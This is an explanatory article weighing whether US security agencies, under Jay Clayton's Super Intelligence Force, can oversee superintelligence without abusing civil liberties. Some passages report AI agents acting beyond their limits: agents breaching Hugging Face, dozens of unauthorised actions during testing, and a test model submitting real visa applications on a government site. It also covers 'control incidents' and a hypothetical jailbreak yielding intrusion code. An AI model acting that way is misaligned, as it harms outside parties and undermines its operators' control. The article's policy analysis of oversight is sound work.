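# Whether national security agencies can be trusted to oversee superintelligence without abusing civil liberties

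## What overseeing superintelligence would mean, and which agencies would do it

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has publicly shown such a system, but several companies are trying to build one, and governments are deciding who should supervise them. In October 2026 President Donald Trump gave the coordinating role in the United States to Jay Clayton, his Director of National Intelligence. The director heads the country's intelligence agencies and is the President's principal adviser on intelligence, according to his office's release *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). Intelligence agencies have long experience guarding secrets and catching foreign spies, but they also hold some of the most intrusive powers a state has over its own citizens. People disagree sharply about whether to trust them with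 AI as well.

The matter became urgent in 2026 because AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, entered outside computer systems without permission: in July OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models, as Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) recounts. Between July and October four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action during training or testing, about half of which reached an outside party, by the count of a security company's co-founder in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

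On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" on websites and in letters, reports and other non-statutory documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force that Clayton leads therefore covers AI of every kind, including ordinary chatbots. Most of the argument about supervision concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

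Security agencies are intelligence services, defence departments and the national security parts of the police. In the United States the main ones are the Pentagon (which the administration calls the Department of War), the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, defends military and classified networks and intercepts foreign communications. It does some of this interception under Section 702, which allows surveillance without individual warrants. The civil liberties at stake are mainly privacy, free speech and association, due process (a fair procedure before the state acts against someone) and freedom from political targeting.

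"Oversight" has two meanings in this debate, and people confuse them. The first, AI oversight, is supervision of AI systems and their developers. The second, checks, is supervision of the security agencies by legislatures, courts, independent boards and inspectors general, the officials who audit a department from inside. When Clayton took his oath in August and promised "proper oversight, transparency, and accountability", he meant checks on the intelligence agencies. An agency could be excellent at finding dangerous abilities in a model without being accountable to anyone for how it uses the model afterwards.

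### The five roles

AI oversight covers at least five jobs. A body that only tests models learns different things and could do different harm than one that can shut down a company.

| Role | What the overseer does | Data and power the overseer gains | Liberties at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Probes models, often before release, for dangerous abilities such as hacking or help with biological weapons | Early access to models, sometimes with their safeguards off; knowledge of software flaws that the models find | Privacy, if the agency turns the same abilities on people's devices and messages |
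| Protecting weights | Helps developers keep spies and thieves away from the files that make up a model | Background information on staff; a view into company networks and possibly into customers' queries | Privacy and free association of staff and users; due process for employees who lose access |
| Receiving incident reports | Collects developers' accounts of break-ins, escapes and near-misses | Activity logs, evidence from the models themselves and any personal data in either; early knowledge of a company's failings | Privacy of bystanders; due process, if reports become evidence for prosecutors |
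| Licensing or stopping a model | Decides whether a developer may train, release or keep running a model | A veto over a company, and over a tool that millions of people use to read and write | Free speech; due process; freedom from political targeting, if officials reward friendly firms |
| Running a state project | Builds or operates the most capable models inside government | Direct use of the models, with no outside company in a position to see or refuse an order | All of the above, political targeting most of all |

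The last column lists what the access would make possible. It is not a record of things agencies have done with AI.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the force in a social media post on 4 October 2026, saying it would coordinate the federal effort so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton chairs the force, and his three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Two of these four leaders, Clayton and Michael, come from security agencies. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth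 are also members, according to the Hindustan Times, which cites press accounts of the charter.

Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer, not a career intelligence officer. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and then led the federal prosecutors in Manhattan until the Senate confirmed him as intelligence chief in July. He has pointed to risk management at the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for governing AI. His background might make him act more like a financial regulator than a spy chief, but the office matters too, and a successor could have a very different background. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the new job as leading "broad domestic technology and economic policy discussions", which is unusual work for a Director of National Intelligence.

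The public knows about the charter mostly from the press. According to the Hindustan Times, the force has 120 days to give Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The force is also to consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. It is unclear from this summary whether the force will examine what companies do to people's liberties, what the government itself might do with AI, or both.

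Counting from the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, puts it at 12 February by counting from 15 October, when the task force held its first official meeting and adopted the charter. At that meeting, the members agreed to commission a study from the President's council of science and technology advisers in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, which have both peaceful and harmful uses; and model control and accountability. None of the three areas is devoted to civil liberties. No draft of the main report had surfaced by mid-November.

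The force coordinates and recommends. It has no known power to license a model, fine a developer or halt a training run, so any enforcement would have to come from bodies with their own legal powers. Its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, cites from Bloomberg. Even so, its leaders warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate fixes, and Clayton said on 17 October that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", as MeriTalk (2026) reports.

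One of those is the Justice Department, which announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. The FBI and the department's National Security Division both have seats on it. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes its work as coordinating criminal and civil cases that involve AI and serving as the department's main contact with Clayton's force. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* explains that prosecutors are to notify the department's task force, when it asks, on opening an AI investigation and again before bringing charges, except in an emergency. This creates a channel between the officials who collect information about AI companies and those who can prosecute them, but gives the department no new powers over developers.

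Clayton's force also inherits the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed at a meeting with Trump in late September. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on it. Trump has described the Accord as "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. By November his administration had not said how it would monitor companies' compliance, according to an Associated Press investigation in Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

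Congress has had little part in this. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. The force's findings go to Trump and Wiles. By contrast, a law Congress passed in December 2025 created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee at the Pentagon, which must study where AI is heading and its risks, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

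### Who holds each role now

Two US government bodies test AI, the NSA and the civilian Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the balance between them has shifted towards the NSA. CAISI is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and since the autumn has officially been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has voluntary agreements with the leading developers and a mandate to evaluate abilities relevant to national security, in biology as well as hacking, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in government.

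The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, has the NSA, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary for the companies. NIST, CAISI's parent, is only consulted.

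This already gives a security agency a formal but narrow role in model testing. The benchmark covers cyber abilities but not, for example, biology. It is also secret, so an outside researcher who thinks the NSA has drawn the line in the wrong place has no obvious way to show it. OpenAI and others in the industry argued that a civilian agency should run the evaluations.

CAISI is in poor shape to compete. The Associated Press found that it has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that it has stopped publishing its research. The government hired one director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That claim rests on those two sources alone, and the White House did not answer specific questions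 about the centre. Critics fear that the White House could mute or alter the centre's findings, while others think that closeness to the President might bring it money and standing.

Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, a civilian ministry, and tests frontier models by agreement with developers. Like CAISI, it has no power to license them. By the Associated Press's comparison, its budget is about eight times CAISI's, or roughly $80 million a year, though Britain has far fewer frontier developers to test.

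Protecting weights is more clearly the NSA's job. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that on 5 June Trump signed a memorandum directing national security agencies to guard frontier models, and the data centres that run them, against foreign adversaries. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is addressed to the heads of the CIA and the FBI, among others, but not to the Secretary of Commerce. Horizon explains that the NSA's AI Security Center is to work with willing companies and could help by vetting staff, hardening data centres and staging mock attacks.

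The centre is also supposed to help against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Detecting distillation means studying patterns in customers' queries, because a distiller looks like a customer who asks a great many questions. Weight protection can therefore involve ordinary users' data, even though it sounds like the least troubling of the five roles. A developer can study those patterns without showing the NSA anyone's conversations, but whether it does would depend on the terms of each partnership.

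More has happened in incident reporting since October than in any other oversight role, prompted by an incident at Anthropic. The company was testing a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August, it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way, and the department processed none of them. After Anthropic disclosed the incident, the force told developers to disclose incidents immediately, and at its first meeting it put Michael in charge of designing the reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

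The next day NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It centres on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker instructed, and in doing so compromises the limits the operator had set. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask developers to share information about control incidents and near-misses with both CAISI and the NSA's centre, and to preserve model weights and test environments as far as investigators need them. In the accompanying announcement, the NSA (2026) calls its centre the Super Intelligence Security Center, apparently the same office renamed under the September naming rule.

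So a civilian body and an intelligence agency would receive the same reports. Those reports matter for privacy because they might include an agent's logs, which record what the agent read and wrote. If the agent has entered a hospital's network, the logs may hold patients' records. NIST is planning guidance on the telemetry and forensic evidence that organisations should keep for AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. While reporting is voluntary, a company can remove personal data or decline to share a log. Clayton has said that the force is considering mandatory reporting, which would need rules on whether the NSA may reuse what it receives for intelligence work and whether prosecutors may see it.

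Michael's position is also awkward because he is designing the channel through which developers report their failures while working for one of their largest prospective customers. In May his department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). He might be stricter with developers because the Pentagon has to rely on their products, but he might also prefer not to learn of a problem that would delay a delivery.

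No federal agency holds a general power to license or stop models. The June order states that its testing provisions do not authorise a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Later that month, the Commerce Department came closest to a federal stop when it used export controls, which it had mostly applied to chips, to restrict foreign access to a particular frontier model. This was a civilian department using an existing law for a security purpose, and Horizon could not yet tell whether it would become regular practice.

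California may go further. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations on 18 November that, if enacted, would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The November elections gave Democrats large majorities in the next Congress, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs of broad support for mandatory incident reporting to Congress and for "kill switches". Wiblin advocates stronger rules, but he concedes that overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

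The United States has no publicly known state project to build superintelligence, but it has some of the parts. Under the June memorandum, the Energy Department is to help plan the computing power that national security agencies will need, including by commissioning new high-security computing facilities and a "test range" for AI. For now, private companies supply the models that would run there, and they can object to what the government wants to do with them, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. A state project would remove that obstacle, and the public would probably know less about it than about any of the other four roles.

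## The case for giving security agencies the lead

Some officials and AI researchers want security agencies to take charge of AI oversight. Their case has five premises, which come from different people:

1. Foreign states want to steal frontier models, and only security agencies have the clearances and counterintelligence staff to stop them.
2. Judging whether a model is dangerous for cyberattacks or weapons takes classified knowledge.
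3. The agencies answer to an elected president, congressional committees, courts and inspectors general, while company executives answer to shareholders.
4. Reforms since the 1970s have built a culture of compliance with the law inside the agencies.
5. Falling behind a rival state would endanger Americans' liberty more than their own agencies do.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes an especially ambitious version of the case in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and then superintelligence. He imagines that AI companies could work with the Pentagon much as Boeing does, or merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture, so researchers would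 not necessarily become military employees. This is mainly a prediction, but he also argues that a government project is the least bad option.

Clayton's programme is much smaller so far. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that Clayton's task force is concentrating on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. Clayton and Aschenbrenner share some premises, but someone could accept them and still want the agencies to do only one or two of the five oversight jobs.

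### Foreign theft

Aschenbrenner argues that the theft of a leading model's weights would wipe out any American lead, and that the developer's safety precautions would then matter little because the thief wouldn't have to follow them. He thinks a private company probably couldn't prevent the theft if it became the top priority of China's main spy service. In his view, companies would need help from the intelligence agencies, and their data centres would eventually need physical protection that only the government can provide.

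*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has already "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs. Outsiders can't easily check this, since much of the evidence would be classified or held by the companies.

The argument gained a concrete example in October 2026, when the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed research, product plans and dealings with the government. The device was plugged into a USB port behind a television and concealed in toilet paper, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. Clayton said the incident showed why winning the AI race was "a national security prerogative" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*).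 But he did not say that a foreign state was behind it, and the charge concerns recorded conversations, not stolen weights. The case is decent evidence that AI companies face threats from insiders and need the FBI, but it provides little evidence about who should supervise their models.

Foreign governments can also misuse a model without stealing it. Frudd describes a report in which Anthropic found that Iran's regime had used the company's models to track and target US Navy ships. Better security for the model weights would not have prevented this misuse, which the company itself reported.

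The theft argument supports giving security agencies a large role in protecting model weights. They know how foreign services recruit insiders and break into networks, and a company can't run its own counterintelligence service abroad. The argument also gives some reason to send them incident reports, at least when a foreign state may be involved. By itself, it does not support letting them license models or run a state project.

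Aschenbrenner disagrees on the last point. He writes that security alone is almost enough to make a government project necessary, because it would require such invasive measures as extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside rooms built for classified material, and less freedom for researchers to leave. But his own comparison with Boeing weakens this argument. Defence contractors guard military secrets under government rules while remaining private companies, so the government could impose strict security on AI developers without taking over their research. Either way, researchers would be among the first people to lose privacy and freedom of movement.

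### Classified knowledge

Suppose a model finds a flaw in widely used software. To judge how much that matters, a tester would want to know whether the flaw is new, whether a foreign service already exploits it, and which military systems run the software. Intelligence agencies hold much of that information. Without it, a tester might overrate a model that rediscovers old flaws, or underrate one that finds a flaw in software that military systems run.

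Representative Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, defended the June order's classified testing process. At a hearing transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), he said that finding a serious unknown flaw had until recently taken skilled researchers months, and that frontier models were collapsing that timeline. He argued that the government "cannot be the last to understand what they can do". The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) likewise expects the order to give officials an "early look" at powerful models.

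There is good reason to keep some of the tests secret. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) sharply criticises the order but grants that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

The argument supports giving security agencies a role in testing and in assessing incident reports that involve serious hacking, but it is much weaker as an argument that *only* they can test. In April 2026 Anthropic was holding back a model called Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, and both the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre had access to it, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). A civilian agency can employ people with security clearances. The Energy Department, which is neither an intelligence service nor part of the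 Pentagon, already holds much of the country's knowledge of nuclear weapons in its laboratories. The NSA has far more money and staff for the work than the civilian centre, which is a practical reason to rely on it now, but Congress could change that by giving the centre a larger budget.

The NSA also wants these models for itself. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). One aim is to acquire the best AI technology faster, according to *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency’s Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026). Advocates could fairly argue that an agency which uses a tool every day learns its dangers better than an occasional tester does. But the NSA would then have a conflict of interest much like Emil Michael's at the Pentagon, because it would want to use the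 same hacking abilities it was testing for danger.

### Accountability

If superintelligence is as powerful as its developers expect, whoever commands it could have something like military power. Aschenbrenner thinks it absurd to leave that power with "a random CEO", who might be able to overthrow the government. Democracies decided long ago that elected governments should control the armed forces, and he wants the same rule for superintelligence. He points out that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, but that laws, courts and norms restrain it, including generals' refusal to follow illegal orders. Those restraints have lasted for centuries. The special governance structures of AI companies, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently a reference to OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

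He also argues that ordinary regulation, with its slow evaluations and standards, couldn't keep up with AI. Once AI systems can improve themselves, he expects the situation to change every week for a year, and someone will have to decide on ambiguous evidence whether to delay a training run by three months while a rival may be catching up. Competing companies would struggle to slow down together, whereas a single chain of command could choose to use part of its lead on safety.

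Security agencies are subject to public checks. The nominee to direct the NSA needed Senate approval, which no AI company's chief executive does, and had to answer written questions from the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), including which of the job's several roles he considered most important. Voters can also change who oversees the agencies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that since the Democrats' victory in November, incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, surveillance and the White House's ties to industry.

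But this argument compares security agencies only with companies, and the government also has civilian agencies. A civilian regulator would also answer to the president, Congress, the courts and an inspector general, and it could do more of its work in public. Accountability to voters is a good reason for the state to hold the power to license or stop a model, and perhaps a reason to prefer a state project to a private one. It gives no reason to choose the NSA over the Commerce Department, so advocates must also argue that the decisions depend on secrets or must be made at wartime speed.

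Companies answer to courts and prosecutors as well as shareholders. Clayton himself said of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", according to MeriTalk's report of his remarks on 17 October. That is an argument for enforcing the law against developers, which the Justice Department and civilian regulators can do without an intelligence agency in charge.

Another weakness of the comparison with the military is that a president can't use nuclear weapons to quietly read a journalist's messages or find protesters, but an AI system might be good at both. Aschenbrenner also relies on people in the chain of command refusing illegal orders. Yet he says in a footnote that a chief executive's coup would not need employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. If he is right about companies, the same could become true of government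 offices.

### A culture of compliance

In the 1970s, congressional investigators exposed domestic spying by the agencies. Congress set up permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves US foreign intelligence surveillance in secret. Later reforms added privacy officials and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. Defenders of the agencies argue that decades of this oversight have changed how their staff work. Analysts must now follow written rules on what the agency may collect about US persons (chiefly citizens and permanent residents), how long it may keep the material and who may see it. Lawyers inside and outside the agency review the results.

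At a public event in 2016, Becky Richards, who became the NSA's first director of privacy and civil liberties in 2014, described Congress, the PCLOB, the Director of National Intelligence and the Justice Department as "different layers" of accountability, according to The Intercept. She also said that these checks let employees suggest new ideas without fear of reprisal, because others will monitor what the agency does with them. An agency that worked this way would use its lawyers to help it do bold things safely, and its staff would have less reason to hide what they were doing.

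Richards was a serving official defending her employer, so her account is evidence of what the system is meant to do, but it doesn't establish how often the system works. Compliance records are better evidence of that. When a reporter asked whether she would trust someone like Donald Trump to oversee these powers, she said that "you want to keep your intelligence community as un-politicized as possible". Amie Stepanovich of Access Now, a digital rights group, replied that trust in the checks fails because nobody knows who will hold office later or how they will interpret their authority. A president can rewrite some of the rules by executive order, so a habit of following the rules offers less protection than it seems.

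Two of Richards' four layers of oversight, the Director of National Intelligence and the Justice Department, now run AI task forces. If the NSA misused what it learned from AI companies, some of the officials responsible for catching the misuse would also be the agency's partners in the project.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it, was more guarded. In *Upholding Democratic Values*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, the commission was "confident that the American system" could adapt to protect both security and liberty in the age of AI. But it added that the principles "do not uphold themselves", and asked for more transparency, better means of redress and stronger checks. It also proposed that agencies use AI to audit their own compliance. This could be an advantage if someone outside the agency sees the results, since software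 might examine every search an analyst makes, while human auditors can only sample them.

But the commission was writing about agencies that use AI, and did not consider whether they should supervise the companies that make it. The agencies' habits of compliance developed under surveillance law, which governs how they collect, keep and search communications. Those habits might carry over to the personal data in incident reports, or in the customer records that help to detect distillation, if Congress or the agencies wrote comparable rules. They are less relevant to licensing, where an official might favour a friendly company without touching anyone's private data. A culture of compliance therefore makes it less risky to give the agencies a role they are already suited to, but it does not show that they are suited to any of the five roles.

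### Rivalry with other states

The rivalry argument starts from the military value of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could decide a war. If an authoritarian state had that lead, it might dictate terms to the United States, and American courts and elections would not protect against this. On this view, some risk of abuse at home is worth accepting, because citizens can still expose and reverse abuses as long as the constitution survives.

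Clayton makes the strategic argument but not the one about liberty. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that in September he called AI a "national security issue" and rejected a pause in development because other countries would carry on. After his task force first met in October, he named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors with significant technical ability. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026).

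Even if all of this is true, it doesn't show that security agencies should supervise AI. Supporters still have to show that putting the agencies in charge would keep America ahead, and people often cite the same fear of China to argue for less supervision by anyone. Trump has resisted tighter regulation, arguing that a slowdown could help Chinese firms, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Rivalry with China is a reason to protect model weights, and to test models if the tests help defend American networks. It is not a reason for security agencies in particular to license models, and an agency that cared most about winning might be reluctant to stop a dangerous one.

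Racing could also make the country less safe. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, named after the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, argued with two co-authors in 2025 that such a push could provoke a pre-emptive strike. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025) explains that they expected rivals to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, and thought this threat would deter everyone from trying. Experts at RAND, a research institute, called the theory optimistic because cloud computing may leave no single site to attack and rivals would struggle to tell how far along a project was. If RAND is right, deterrence is less reliable than Schmidt hopes, and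 the case for staying ahead is somewhat stronger.

Rivalry supports a state project more than any other role, because the government could pool chips and researchers and direct them at defence. A failure of the checks would also do the most damage in a state project, and Aschenbrenner is unsure that officials could run one well. He notes that Congress did not know about the original Manhattan Project and says this should not happen again. He suggests Senate confirmation for the project's key officials and a coalition of democracies whose members could restrain one another. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven features to reduce the risks of such a project. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "scarcely any attention" had gone into how the checks would work, although he expected the project to begin within about four years.

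## The case against giving security agencies the lead

Critics say existing checks already fail to control the security agencies' surveillance powers, let alone new powers over AI. In October 2026, Democratic senators Ron Wyden of Oregon and Adam Schiff of California wrote to Clayton about a surveillance court ruling that the administration had kept secret past its legal deadline. They said the delay made it "unclear why Congress or the American people should trust this administration" to obey the other limits on Section 702, according to Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. Wyden is the longest-serving member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, so he has seen classified material that most critics haven't.

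Three advocacy groups have argued this at more length: the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). Their statements predate the Super Intelligence Force and mostly concern how agencies use AI, rather than who should supervise the companies that make it. Their complaints therefore need some adapting to support a case against putting a security agency in charge of AI oversight.

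### Secrecy

People can't challenge an abuse they don't know about. Guariglia (2026), an EFF analyst who submitted testimony to a House subcommittee in June, wrote that government secrecy "prevents the public and lawmakers from knowing when generative AI models make mistakes". Agencies classify what they do, and he expects this to combine with the secrecy of AI companies, which treat their training data and methods as trade secrets. Someone a system wrongly identified as a threat might then be unable to get the evidence from either the agency or the company.

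The people responsible for checking the agencies can also lack information. EPIC (2024), in comments to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, noted that the surveillance court had reprimanded intelligence agencies for failing to disclose information about noncompliance. EPIC also described a government report showing that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not know how much personal data the agencies were buying from commercial brokers, what kinds they bought or what they did with it. Clayton now runs that office. If it couldn't keep track of these purchases, there is some reason to doubt that it would keep track of what the agencies did with AI companies' data.

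A large part of the problem is that court rulings can come too late. If an agency used developers' reports to watch a campaign group before an election, a ruling two years later would do the group little good.

Defenders can answer that cleared officials and judges still catch abuses that the public can't see. The surveillance court found the problem that Wyden and Schiff want made public, and official figures show that the FBI mostly follows the rules on searching for Americans' messages. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the administration put the compliance rate at 98.9%, while the Justice Department's inspector general found 98.6% for the year to April 2025.

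But the FBI ran more than 57,000 such searches in 2023, according to Hamadanchy (2026), who testified for the ACLU in June. At that volume, a failure rate of 1.4% would mean about 800 improper searches a year. The inspector general also declined to conclude that the FBI's problems were "entirely in the past". And a compliance rate can't include searches that nobody recorded, which the unpublished ruling was reportedly about.

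Secrecy is a weaker objection to some oversight jobs than to others. Outsiders don't need to know how the NSA protects a data centre from Chinese spies, and publishing the details would help the spies. A secret decision to stop a model, or to let a dangerous one go ahead, is much harder to defend, because the company, its users and rival experts might have good reasons to think it wrong.

### Conflict of interest

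A defender who finds a software flaw wants the software's maker to fix it, but a spy may want to keep it open as a way into other people's computers. The government does both jobs. Guariglia's testimony cites EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the NSA developed and kept for surveillance, and that hostile states and other attackers later obtained and used. The NSA has had a similar double role in cryptography, both strengthening and breaking codes.

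Frontier models make this conflict worse because they find flaws so quickly. If the NSA tests a model before release, it may learn of flaws before the makers of the affected software do. It then has to choose between warning them and keeping quiet. Guariglia thinks AI "decisively tilts the scales in favor of disclosure" because other people's models will soon find the same flaw, which makes secrecy less useful to the agency and a quick fix more valuable to everyone. He wants the government to commit fully to disclosing flaws and helping to fix them.

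He is probably right about what would be best for the public, but an agency might draw the opposite lesson and use a flaw at once because it will stay secret for only a few weeks. During the government's early access under the June order, the NSA might have a new flaw almost to itself for up to 30 days.

Incident reports raise the same difficulty. When an AI agent breaks into a company's network, a thorough report explains how it got in. A civilian agency would mainly want the weakness fixed. An intelligence agency might also notice that a foreign ministry runs the same software, and could then prefer to leave the weakness unfixed so it can spy on the ministry.

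Security agencies and civil-liberties testers can also disagree about what counts as a safe model. If a model refused to compile files on people who attended a demonstration, a tester worried about civil liberties would count that as a success, but an agency that wanted the model for surveillance might count it as a fault. Guariglia cites the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic make its technology available for all purposes, which he takes to include mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, who is designing the incident-reporting system, works for the same department. He told the task force about his progress on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

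The NSA has a decent answer on software flaws, which is that the military networks it defends use much of the same commercial software as everyone else, so leaving a flaw open endangers them too. Moving the tests to the Commerce Department wouldn't remove the conflict, because a president could order Commerce to pass on what it found. But the move would give a second agency, with no spying operation of its own to protect, a record of which flaws it had handed over and when.

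A conflict of interest among the leaders of Clayton's task force can do only limited harm as long as the task force can only coordinate and recommend. The objection would be much more serious if Congress gave the same officials the power to issue licenses.

### From safety report to surveillance file

Hamadanchy expects the surveillance tools that immigration officers now use against one group to spread to other federal police forces, which could turn them on people exercising their constitutional rights. Information that a company hands over for safety reasons could spread in the same way. There is no public evidence that an agency has passed on AI incident reports like this, but a hypothetical case helps show which laws would restrict it.

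Suppose that a week before a large protest, a man gets past a chatbot's safeguards and has it write code to break into a city police department's computers. The chatbot's developer closes his account and reports the incident to the government. To show how he did it, the developer attaches his conversations and those of 40 other users who had asked about the police and the protest. One of them is a student who only wanted help with a leaflet for the protest. Months later, an intelligence analyst searches for her by name.

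The main obstacle to the developer attaching her conversation is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. Hamadanchy describes it as prohibiting email, social media and internet providers from disclosing customers' sensitive data to law enforcement without a warrant or, in some cases, a court order. But Congress passed the act in 1986, and it isn't settled how far it covers conversations with a chatbot. It also has exceptions, including one for emergencies in which someone could die.

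Another law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, makes sharing easier. CNA explains that it protects companies whose defensive monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping rules, and that it expires in December 2026. The act requires companies to remove personal information they know is unrelated to a threat before they share data under it. That might protect the student, if the act applied to this report and someone at the company read her conversation closely enough to see that she was harmless. On its incident reporting form, the federal cybersecurity agency asks for personal information only when it is necessary to understand the incident, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). This limit is sensible, but it is not law.

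The company would mostly be under pressure to send more, and a nervous company lawyer might well attach everything. The voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA would not treat this as a control incident, because a user told the model what to do. But Stan reports that Michael's planned reporting system is broader and covers "jailbreaks", which trick a model past its safeguards. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force has also called incident notification a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, though without naming any penalties.

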